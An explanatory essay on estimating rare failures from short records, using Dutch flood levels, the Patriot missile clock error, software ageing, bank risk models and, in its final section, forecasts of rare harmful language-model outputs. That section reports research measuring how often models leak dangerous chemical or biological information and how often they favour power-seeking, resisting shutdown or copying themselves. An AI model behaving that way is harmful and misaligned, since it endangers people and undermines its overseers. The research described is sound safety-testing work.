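
*Comparison of tail models and data for extreme value analysis*, by de Valk and van den Brink, reports that Dutch engineers now need return levels for periods of up to several million years, but the water level records go back only 70 to 140 years. One remedy is to simulate more weather.

Their 2023 report uses output from a seasonal forecasting system. Each forecast starts from the real state of the atmosphere, but after a few weeks its storms no longer match the real ones, so the rest of the forecast shows weather that could have occurred but didn't. A second model converts the wind and air pressure into water levels along the coast. Together the simulations cover about 8,000 years.

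They put the 10,000-year level at Hoek van Holland at 4.61 m, with a standard deviation of 0.17 m. The previous official estimate, from 2017, was 5.09 m, with a standard deviation of 0.26 m. By van Dantzig's line, this 48 cm drop corresponds to less than a quarter of the flood probability. At Harlingen, in the north, both the old and new estimates were 5.09 m.

With 8,000 years of data and one exceedance a year, the standard error of ξ would fall from 0.12 to about 0.01. But the simulated years all come from the same models. If those models make the worst storms too weak, all 8,000 years will have that error, and simulating another 8,000 won't reveal it. De Valk and van den Brink use measurements to correct systematic errors in the simulated water levels, and their stated uncertainty allows for the errors that remain. This is sensible, but the measurements contain very few extreme floods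 to check the models against. Because the method is new, the Dutch water authority also commissioned a check of the program code, described in Rijkswaterstaat's *Bevindingen code review*.

### How high to build

Even a perfect estimate of the 10,000-year level would not tell the Dutch whether 10,000 years was the right standard. Van Dantzig treated this as a problem of cost. Let p₀ be the yearly chance that the sea exceeds the present dike, V the value of everything behind it, k the cost of raising it by a metre and r the interest rate. If ξ is zero, raising the dike by X metres reduces the yearly chance to p₀e^(−αX), where α is 1/σ. The cost of building, plus a fund large enough to cover all expected future losses, is:

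kX + p₀Ve^(−αX)/r

This is lowest when the next centimetre costs as much to build as it saves in expected losses:

X = (1/α) ln(αp₀V/(rk))

Because of the logarithm, doubling the land's value adds only about a quarter of a metre to the best height. His full version also allowed for economic growth and sinking dikes. With the most pessimistic reasonable value for every constant, it gave 6.73 m at Hoek van Holland. He thought that about 6 m would be safe enough.

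The Delta Committee kept to a design level of 5 m. Van Dantzig had assumed that if the water rose even slightly above the critical level, everything behind the dike would be lost. The committee pointed out that a small excess over the design level need not cause a disaster. A weak dike, however, can fail before the water reaches its design level. In 1953 the first dikes gave way at about two in the morning, three hours before the expected high tide.

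Later studies found the same weakness along the rivers. Engineers had designed many river dikes for a water level with a 1 in 1,250 chance of occurring each year, but according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, such a dike system often had around a 1 in 100 chance of failing. Since 2017, Dutch standards have therefore limited the probability of flooding, which depends on the strength of the dike as well as the height of the water.

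## The Patriot missile battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the area but did not fire at the missile. Its computer had been running for about 100 hours without a restart, and the effect of a tiny rounding error had been growing since it started. In the first few hours of that run, the battery should have been able to track the missile normally.

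### Looking in the wrong place

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, investigated the failure. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and marks out a small area, called the *range gate*, around that point. The computer then processes only echoes from inside the gate. If the object appears there, it counts as a confirmed Scud, and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer ignores the missile's echo.

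The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… in binary

The computer used 24-bit numbers, so it kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. The mathematician Douglas Arnold (1996), in *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, works out the consequences. The dropped digits are worth about 0.000000095, so the computed time fell behind by that many seconds with every tenth of a second. In 100 hours the clock counted 3.6 million tenths:

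3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travelling at 1,676 metres per second covers more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift after different running times.

| Hours since start | Time error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
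| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 1,676 metres per second, the last distance would be about 575 metres, and the Scud would still be far outside the gate. Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which GAO estimated would happen after about 20 hours. At that rate, the shift after 100 hours was about 250%.

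The rounding error should have been harmless. As the computer scientist Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are too small by the same proportion, the time between them is wrong by only about one part in a million. For pulses a second apart, the error is about a microsecond, in which a Scud would travel less than two millimetres.

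The error became dangerous when programmers adapted the old software for fast ballistic missiles. They wrote a more accurate routine for converting clock time but didn't insert it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The program then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled, and the result was off by the full error that had built up since the last restart.

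### Two weeks' warning

The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept batteries in fixed positions and used them against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

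The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous operation. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials never used the data to work out this limit. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more.

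Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later, they sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't specify how long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army documents that the Associated Press obtained, differs slightly from GAO's account. It reports that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February but that nobody installed it in the battery before the attack. This is compatible with GAO's date, since the software could have taken two more days to reach Dhahran. The article also reports that nobody alerted the operators, which is harder to reconcile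 with the message GAO describes. Even if GAO is right, the operators could not have acted on that message with any precision.

Army investigators considered the software fault the most likely cause but said nobody would ever know for sure. Tracking the Scud would not have guaranteed a hit, and Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

An Army report said that technicians had attached no significance to the software change because they had seen no related tracking problems before. But operators had usually shut the computers off briefly after several hours, so most earlier runs were too short to show the problem.

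### A thousand perfect tests

Suppose the Army had tested the faulty software 1,000 times, for four hours each time, with a restart before every test. By the end of each test, the gate would have shifted by about 27 metres, or 10%, and the battery could still have tracked a Scud.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the zero-failure bound is 0.3% per four-hour run. If the hazard rate were constant, 100 hours of operation would equal 25 such runs, and the chance of failure would be at most 1 − 0.997^25, or about 7%. But GAO calculated that the battery would have been unable to track any Scud that arrived after about the 20th hour. A million failure-free four-hour tests would have lowered the calculated risk to less than 0.01%, but tracking would still have failed after about 20 hours.

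More short tests could not have exposed the fault, because each restart set the clock back to zero. Even a thousand four-hour tests would never have reached the 21st hour. One 24-hour test with a simulated Scud at the end would have exposed the fault.

Short tests could still have given a warning if the testers had measured the position of the gate instead of recording only whether the battery tracked the target. They would have found that the gate had shifted 7 metres after one hour and 27 metres after four, and could have extrapolated to longer runs. They would have had to look at the trend within each run, because the results would have been almost identical from one test to the next.

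### Software ageing

Researchers call this gradual deterioration *software ageing*, although nothing wears out physically. Trivedi (2021) defines an ageing-related bug as a fault that makes errors accumulate in a running program or its surroundings, so that the program fails more often or performs worse. A typical example is a *memory leak*, in which a program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. The program fails some time after the fault first takes effect, so it will pass a test that ends too early. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, for a mathematical model of such a system, that the failure rate settles to a constant if there are no leaks and increases as leaks accumulate.

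Leaks are common in software that passes ordinary tests. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, asked AI tools to write server applications in three programming languages, checked that the applications worked, and ran each under load for 48 hours. Memory use rose steadily in most of them, while changes in response time were mixed. Comparable programs written by human developers showed similar or stronger trends.

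The software that runs language models can also leak memory. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) tested different set-ups for serving models in six 36-hour runs. Response times and error rates stayed practically steady, so users would have noticed almost no change, but the server's memory use grew in every run, by between 1.8 and 157 kilobytes per hour. Even the fastest leak would use only about 110 megabytes in a month, which is harmless on a modern server, but the study shows that a system can change internally while its outputs stay steady.

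Memory use sometimes grew unevenly. In the set-up with the fastest leak, it stayed level for long periods and then jumped by several megabytes. In the set-up with the slowest leak, it rose for the first few hours and then nearly levelled off. Someone who watched either for only an hour or two could have badly misjudged the long-term trend. Cotroneo and Cukic ran each set-up only once, so the exact rates are uncertain.

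### The Boeing 787 counter

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on every Boeing 787 at least once every 120 days (Federal Register, 2015). The units that control the aircraft's generators each contain a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. The software probably counted hundredths of a second in a signed 32-bit number, which would overflow after 2^31 hundredths, or 248.6 days.

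A 787 has four main control units, but this redundancy gave little protection against the counter. If all four units had started together, they would shut down together after 248 days. The aircraft would lose all its alternating current, whatever it was doing, and the pilots could lose control. Starting the units on different days would at least have spread out the failures.

Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. A large fleet might never have revealed it, because a thousand aircraft that each restart every month can fly for years without any counter nearing its limit. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the order with a requirement to install new software.

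### Long tests, fast tests and restarts

The most direct remedy is an *endurance test*, which runs the system without a restart for at least as long as it will ever run in use. The Army ran one on the Patriot after the Dhahran failure. Such a test is useful only if the system has to perform its critical task late enough in the run, since a Patriot left on for 100 hours with nothing to track would have appeared to work.

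An endurance test's result also applies only to the software version tested. If Skeel's account is right, the original Patriot software would probably have passed a 100-hour test, because its errors cancelled. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and any of those changes could have made an earlier endurance test irrelevant. A 24-hour test is short enough to repeat after every change, which is much less feasible with a 248-day test.

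Testers can try to save time with *accelerated testing*, which makes damage build up faster. Zhao, Jin and colleagues made a simulated online bookshop use up memory faster and fitted a statistical model to the resulting failures. In the simplest case, the time to failure is the spare memory divided by the leak rate. A program with 1,000 megabytes to spare that leaks 1 megabyte per hour will run out after 1,000 hours, so testers who speed up the leak a hundredfold will see the failure after 10 hours.

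This assumes that the program fails in the same way at the higher rate, and that the testers know how to convert accelerated time into ordinary time. A heavier workload may not make the failure appear any sooner. When Cotroneo and Cukic ran one set-up at full capacity, it handled about 23,000 requests and leaked 31 kilobytes per hour. At low load it handled about 6,000 requests and leaked 103 kilobytes per hour. A tester who assumed the leak was proportional to the number of requests would have used the busy run to predict about 8 kilobytes per hour for the quiet one, less than a tenth of the measured rate. There was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance, but Cotroneo and Cukic think the leak depends mainly on elapsed time.

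The Patriot's clock error also grew with elapsed time, so showing the radar more targets would not have made it grow faster. Testers could have seen the failure without a long wait by starting the clock at 100 hours, or the 787's counter at 247 days, but they would first have had to suspect the clock or the counter.

Scheduled restarts can prevent failures even when nobody has found the fault. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed shutting a program down in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean state. For a server, they suggested doing this at the quietest time. Restarting the Patriot every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20% and taken the battery out of action for about 0.3% of the time.

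Restarts also make short tests informative again. If no run in deployment lasts longer than eight hours, eight-hour tests cover every stage of a run, and the zero-failure bound per run is valid as long as the test conditions match those in use. This works only if restarting removes whatever has built up. Restarting doesn't empty a full disk, and a long-running AI agent may reload the same misleading notes.

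The interval between restarts must also be shorter than the time to failure. Engineers can choose it from measurements of a running system, and *A Survey of Software Aging and Rejuvenation Studies* (Cotroneo, Natella and colleagues) reviews statistical methods for doing so. The FAA's 120-day limit for the 787 leaves room for a mistake, because an airline that missed one power-down would still make the next at 240 days, before the failure. With the Israeli data, the Army could have set a similar limit for the Patriot two weeks before the attack.

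## Bank risk models before the 2008 crisis

The Patriot's clock error grew at a constant rate, so anyone who measured it could have calculated when it would become dangerous. The risk in a bank's investments is much less predictable and can triple within weeks. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, large banks decided how much risk they could take using estimates based mainly on the previous few years of market prices. Those years had been calm, so the estimates were low when the crisis began.

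### Value at risk

*Value at risk*, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated chance of exceeding over a stated period. A bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99% level should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Bankers call such a day an *exception*. VaR does not measure how large the loss could be on an exception day.

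In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), O'Brien and Szerszen of the Federal Reserve studied the daily figures of five large American banks. Three of the banks used *historical simulation*, in which a bank calculates what its current holdings would have gained or lost on each day in a recent window and sorts the results from worst to best. With 1,000 days in the window, the 99% VaR is roughly the tenth-worst loss. The five banks' windows ranged from one to five years.

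Historical simulation doesn't assume that price moves follow a bell curve, but it treats tomorrow as a random draw from the days in the window. This assumption is poor because of *volatility clustering*, the tendency of large price moves to follow large ones and small moves to follow small ones.

Suppose a bank's daily results follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of $10 million in quiet markets and $30 million in turbulent ones. The correct 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or $23 million in quiet markets and $70 million in turbulent ones. The bank estimates VaR from a five-year window of 1,250 trading days, all of them quiet, and then turbulence begins.

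| Time since turbulence began | Turbulent share of window | Estimated VaR | Daily chance of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | $23 million | 22% |
| 3 months | 5% | $29 million | 17% |
| 1 year | 20% | $49 million | 5% |
| 5 years | 100% | $70 million | 1% |

### Nine years without an exception

The Swiss bank UBS used a five-year window. It recorded no exceptions from 1998 to 2006, according to the blogger frashe (2009). An accurate 99% VaR would have produced about 22 exceptions over those nine years, and if the days were independent, its chance of producing none was about 1 in 7 billion. The record was therefore strong evidence that the model set VaR too high. The international rules of the time penalised banks for too many exceptions but not for too few.

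The zero-failure bound for those nine years is 0.13% per day. UBS's *Registration Document* (2009) reports 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008. The 2008 figure is about 20% of trading days, or 150 times the bound. UBS had removed its hard-to-sell American mortgage investments from the calculation at the start of 2008, so the 50 exceptions came from the rest of its trading. The bank blamed extreme market moves and hedges that stopped tracking the investments they were supposed to protect. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, its VaR and stress tests had relied on five years of "relatively positive growth".

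The five American banks followed the same pattern. Before June 2007 they had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was about twice what it should have been. This was partly because they counted fees and commissions in their daily results, which offset some trading losses, but left this income out of VaR. After June 2007, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on about 5% and 10%. Yet over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%. Someone who checked only this long-run rate would have approved models that overstated risk for years and then greatly understated it in the crisis.

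The number of exceptions was also a poor guide to which banks were in danger. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a trade article from late 2007, reports that Lehman Brothers had had only three exceptions that year. Lehman used a 95% level, at which about nine would have been normal over three quarters. It collapsed in September 2008. VaR measures losses from price changes, but a bank can also fail because its lenders refuse to renew their loans.

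VaR also gave little idea of the size of the losses. UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed investments in 2007, according to the finance professor Philippe Jorion. Its one-day VaR that year averaged 159 million Swiss francs. If we assume that the days are independent, this scales up to about 2.5 billion francs for a year, or a little over $2 billion.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that its GEO hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained, "We were seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves ..." (quoted in Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2011, *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*).

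The paper's published version, *How unlucky is 25 sigma*, calculates that if market moves followed a bell curve, a single 25-standard-deviation day would come about once in 10^135 years. In *One Question for David Viniar*, the journalist Felix Salmon objects that markets were volatile in August 2007, but not *that* volatile. A better explanation is that Goldman's estimate of the standard deviation was far too small for that month, or the bell curve was the wrong shape, or both. Chebyshev's inequality allows a move of 25 true standard deviations on up to one day in 625, or once every two and a half years of trading. But several such days in a row would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the true standard deviation had risen.

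Kay (2015) recalls in *It's too risky to rely on financial risk models* that in January 2015 Viniar's successor described another loss as a 20-standard-deviation event. For more than three years the Swiss central bank had promised to keep a euro worth at least 1.20 francs, and it had just ended that policy in a single morning. The standard deviation was tiny because the exchange rate had barely moved for much of the time the policy was in force. A longer record of calm days under the policy would have made the estimate more precise, but no better as a guide to what would happen after the policy ended.

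### Steady gains and a rare loss

Some investment strategies are designed to produce steady results. Suppose a fund sells insurance against market crashes. It earns $1 million in premiums in an ordinary month, but each month has a 1 in 200 chance of a crash that costs it $250 million. The fund has a 74% chance (0.995^60) of getting through five years without a crash.

The table also uses *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes.

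| | Five-year record without a crash | True long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| Months with a loss | 0 of 60 | 1 in 200 |
| Average monthly result | $1 million gain | $0.26 million loss |
| Standard deviation | 0 | $17.7 million |
| 99% monthly VaR | No loss | No loss |
| 99% expected shortfall | No loss | $124.5 million |

The fund loses money in the long run, but if 1,000 funds followed this strategy, about 740 would have a perfect record after five years. The strategy is profitable only if the monthly chance of a crash is below 1 in 251. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence would take almost 63 years without a crash.

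The sample variance misses the crash because the fund's five-year record doesn't contain one, but VaR misses it even when the analyst knows the true probabilities. The 99% VaR is the loss that the fund has a 1% chance of exceeding. A crash happens in only 0.5% of months, so the VaR shows no loss. A trader whose only constraint was a 99% VaR limit could sell as much of this insurance as the market would buy. Expected shortfall does include the crash, because it is the average loss in the worst 1% of months. Half of those months are crashes that lose $250 million and half are ordinary months that gain $1 million, so the expected shortfall is (250 − 1)/2 = $124.5 million. But an analyst who calculated it from the five-year record would still find no loss.

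### Does calm make a crisis more likely?

In these examples, calm hides a risk that is already there. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that calm also creates risk, because people who see little danger borrow more. Adrian and Shin argued in 2014 that VaR limits can increase borrowing in calm periods even if nobody becomes more optimistic.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of its own money and a daily VaR limit of $700 million. If the standard deviation of its investments' returns is 1% a day, VaR is 2.33% of their value, and the bank can hold $30 billion of investments by borrowing $20 billion. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5%, the bank can hold $60 billion by borrowing $50 billion. Its VaR is the same, but a 17% fall in prices would now wipe out its own money, compared with 33% before. If the standard deviation then returns to 1%, VaR doubles and the bank has to sell half its investments.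 When many banks sell at once, prices fall further.

O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that this last step had a very strong effect in 2007 and 2008. The banks' VaRs rose together, but over months, which may be too slow to cause the forced selling that the theory predicts.

To test Minsky's idea, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (*Learning from History*, 2018) collected stock prices from 60 countries, going back to 1800 for Britain and the United States, and the dates of 259 banking crises. They measured volatility as the standard deviation of twelve monthly inflation-adjusted returns. Because normal volatility varies between countries and over decades, they compared each value with a slowly changing national trend estimated only from earlier data. They then estimated how the chance of a crisis starting depended on volatility above and below trend in previous years, controlling for national income,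 inflation, government debt and political institutions.

After these adjustments, prolonged low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility didn't. Over a five-year window, a 1% decrease in volatility below its trend went with a 1.01% increase in the probability of a crisis. The effect was smaller for windows of one year (0.64%) and ten years (0.84%). If these are percentage points, as is usual for this kind of model, the effect is large, since a typical rich country has about a 2.7% chance of a banking crisis each year, or one crisis every 37 years. When a year in which a crisis began was compared with a year in which none did, a forecast based on low volatility gave the crisis year the higher risk about 76% of the time. Lending and bank borrowing also rose after calm periods, though the data on these go back only to the 1960s and 1980s.

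The researchers found no relationship between low volatility and later crises from 1800 to 1913, which they attribute to the small role of stock markets at the time. They also found none in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, whichever of two lists of crises they used. Crises spread between countries, so the 259 crises are far from independent. When the researchers grouped them into 48 episodes, volatility in the preceding five years was only about half a percentage point below trend on average, though the difference was statistically significant. They also couldn't rule out that unusually high volatility is just as dangerous as unusually low volatility. The study is reasonable evidence that long calm periods tend to come before more borrowing and more crises in modern economies, but a regulator can't use it to measure how much danger a particular calm period has created.

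### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, argues in *The Black Swan* (2007) that nobody can learn the probabilities of rare events from samples like these. The rarer the event, the fewer examples there are and the larger the error in its estimated probability. Nor can anyone tell from the sample whether it is big enough, because that depends on how heavy the distribution's tail is, which has to be estimated from the same sample.

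*Market Turmoil from Subprime to Jerome Kerveil*, a trade article that draws on Taleb, goes further and claims that such events aren't in the tail of the distribution at all. Its examples include the enormous losses that the traders Nick Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel caused at their banks with unauthorised bets. A history of market prices contains no information about whether a bank's own employees are hiding trades.

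Some statisticians reply that better models can use the available data well enough to be useful. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, a paper published in a journal in 2000, combine a model of changing volatility with extreme value theory. The volatility model, called GARCH, updates the variance every day:

today's variance = b₀ + b₁ × (yesterday's variance) + b₂ × (yesterday's unexpected return)²

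Suppose b₀ is 0.02, b₁ is 0.90 and b₂ is 0.08, with returns in per cent, and the standard deviation has settled at 1%. After an unexpected 5% fall, the new variance is 0.02 + 0.90 + 2.00 = 2.92, so the standard deviation rises to 1.7% overnight. Historical simulation would count the same fall as only one of 1,250 days.

McNeil and Frey then divide each past day's unexpected return by the standard deviation that the model gave for that day. This removes most of the clustering, which matters because extreme value theory in its basic form assumes independent values. Faldzinski warns that applying it directly to raw returns tends to give poor estimates. To the largest of the rescaled losses, McNeil and Frey fit the generalized Pareto distribution, the curve that hydrologists use for floods. Slides by Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) give the final step:

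VaR = μ + σz

expected shortfall = μ + σ × (average rescaled loss beyond z)

Here μ and σ are the model's forecasts of the mean and standard deviation of the next day's loss, and z is the level that only 1% of rescaled losses exceed. If μ is zero and z is 2.8, VaR is 2.8% of the portfolio when σ is 1% and 8.4% when σ is 3%.

*Is there a "good" Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) claims that a model of this type would have protected banks' trading portfolios in 2008. But O'Brien and Szerszen found that, for the five American banks, GARCH models still produced too many exceptions during the crisis, though the exceptions no longer came in clusters. The models' risk estimates also rose too much after single days with large losses. With extreme value theory added, their estimates of expected shortfall were about right before the crisis but too low during it. In Tran and Tran's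 *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, however, simple GARCH models easily beat the internal models of seven large international banks.

The two sides are partly talking about different probabilities. Suppose a statistician has 1,000 rescaled daily losses, fits the tail to the largest 100 and estimates its shape parameter ξ as 0.25. The standard error formula gives a 95% interval for ξ of about 0 to 0.5. The 99% VaR, the loss that the bank exceeds on one day in 100, is then 2.3σ to 4.3σ above the cutoff for the largest 100 losses, where σ is the scale of the fitted curve, treated as known. The loss that the bank exceeds on one day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years, is 6.9σ to 61σ above the cutoff. So McNeil and Frey's method can usefully estimate a 99% VaR, which UBS's model failed badly to do. Taleb is right about the losses that come once in several decades, which are the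 ones that can destroy a bank.

### Capital for a bad year

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, agreed in 2016 to replace 99% VaR with expected shortfall in its rules on how much capital banks need against trading losses. Expected shortfall, as used in these rules, is the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The two measures are almost the same for a bell curve (2.34 standard deviations for expected shortfall and 2.33 for VaR), but expected shortfall is higher when extreme losses are more likely than a bell curve predicts. The crash-insurance fund's 99% VaR shows no loss, while its expected shortfall is about $49 million a month.

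Switching to expected shortfall would achieve little if banks could still calculate it from a few calm years, so they must calibrate it to the 12-month period of stress that would have been worst for their current holdings, using a history that goes back at least to 2007. Recent calm no longer lowers the estimate, which also weakens the link between calm markets and borrowing.

A GARCH model gives better forecasts for the next day but would make a poor capital rule, because the capital requirement would fall during calm years and then jump in a crisis, when banks find it hardest to raise money. *Value at Risk and Extreme Returns* notes that financial institutions often prefer long-run estimates for a similar reason: they don't want to keep changing their traders' limits.

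Estimating expected shortfall as accurately as VaR requires a larger sample. A past period of stress can also be a poor guide to new kinds of investment. In 2006, a bank could have learned little from earlier crises about complex securities built from subprime mortgages, because few of those securities had existed during those crises. After its losses, UBS relied less on VaR and more on stress tests built around imagined chains of market shocks, but it warned that a real crisis could still be worse than its scenarios.

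## Rare outputs of language models

Testers can send a language model the same query a thousand times and count the bad answers, whereas a bank can't replay a trading day to see how else it might have gone. Two queries might each get a harmless answer in a test, even though one gets a harmful answer 1% of the time and the other once in a billion times. Researchers at Anthropic used such differences to forecast failures among far more queries than they had tested. Their forecasts were much better than those based on the mean and standard deviation of the same results, but such forecasts can still miss a kind of failure that the test queries never trigger.

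### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the *elicitation probability*, p, the probability that a single sampled answer to a given query is a specified bad output. If testers sample one answer to each of a thousand queries and all pass, the result supports only the zero-failure bound of 0.3%. Testers learn much more if they know p for each query, just as traffic engineers learn more from measuring near misses than from counting crashes.

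Testers can measure p by sampling many answers to each query. If the bad output is one particular sentence, they can calculate its probability much faster. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so testers can multiply the probabilities of the sentence's tokens to get its exact probability without sampling. This works even when the probability is far too small to measure by sampling. However, the result doesn't include the many other sentences that would give away the same information.

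Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest p among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p is above some threshold, such as 0.5.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

### A straight line through ten points

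A straight line fitted to the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 1, which makes no sense. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each p into an *elicitation score*:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A p of 0.001 gives a score of −1.93, a p of 0.5 gives 0.37, and a p of 0.99 gives 4.60. The score has no upper or lower limit, so any score on an extended line converts back into a valid probability.

The next step uses only the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the level that 1 query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth-highest marks the level that 1 in 100 reaches. Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

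ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because high scores are rarer. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

This is essentially Wemelsfelder's method for Dutch water levels, with the same assumption that the shape parameter ξ is zero. Under that assumption, every tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount to the highest score, and so multiplies −ln p by the same factor each time.

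In an invented test of 1,000 queries, the highest p is 0.001 and the tenth-highest is 0.0001. Their values of −ln p are 6.91 and 9.21, so −ln p falls by a quarter from the 1-in-100 level to the 1-in-1,000 level. If the line continues, −ln p will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Queries | −ln p of worst query | Score ψ | p of worst query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
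| 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 0.054 |

If the ordinary queries follow the same pattern, the average p is about 8 in a million. A test that collected one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have a more than 99% chance of showing no failures, yet a million queries in deployment would produce about eight. The worst query has only a 5% chance of drawing a bad output, so it adds very little to that total. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was very dangerous.

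Extreme value theory allows other tail shapes, so the straight line needs some justification. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Jones and colleagues expect a similar pattern here because searching more queries for the worst one is a little like training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for it depends on the tests.

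### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They calculated how likely each query was to draw one particular harmful sentence from two Claude models and from their *base models*, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They then used batches of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the calculated values.

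On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. With 1,000 queries, the average miss was a factor of about 20, and Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts for 90,000 queries based on tests of 900 were within a factor of ten. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error was still below 0.02.

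In a smaller but more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained a key term from the harmful information. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst one in the test. When every test query had a p below 0.5 but a later query exceeded 0.5, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

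Jones and colleagues also studied behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.05 over all the questions, and 0.14 where no system prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option. Forecasts are most needed in those cases. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can respond freely.

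The largest deployments in these tests had 900 times as many queries as the test batch. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extrapolate to a million times as many, roughly a thousand times further than the tests did. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the tests did not measure the effect of distribution shift. In practice, attackers change their queries when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

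### What the mean and standard deviation missed

Jones and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that calculates the mean and standard deviation of all the test scores and assumes that they follow a bell curve. People do something similar informally when they take steady results as a sign that nothing terrible will happen. The simpler method underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores, and its underestimates tended to be larger. On the individual multiple-choice questions, its estimates were too low roughly 90% of the time, compared with 24%.

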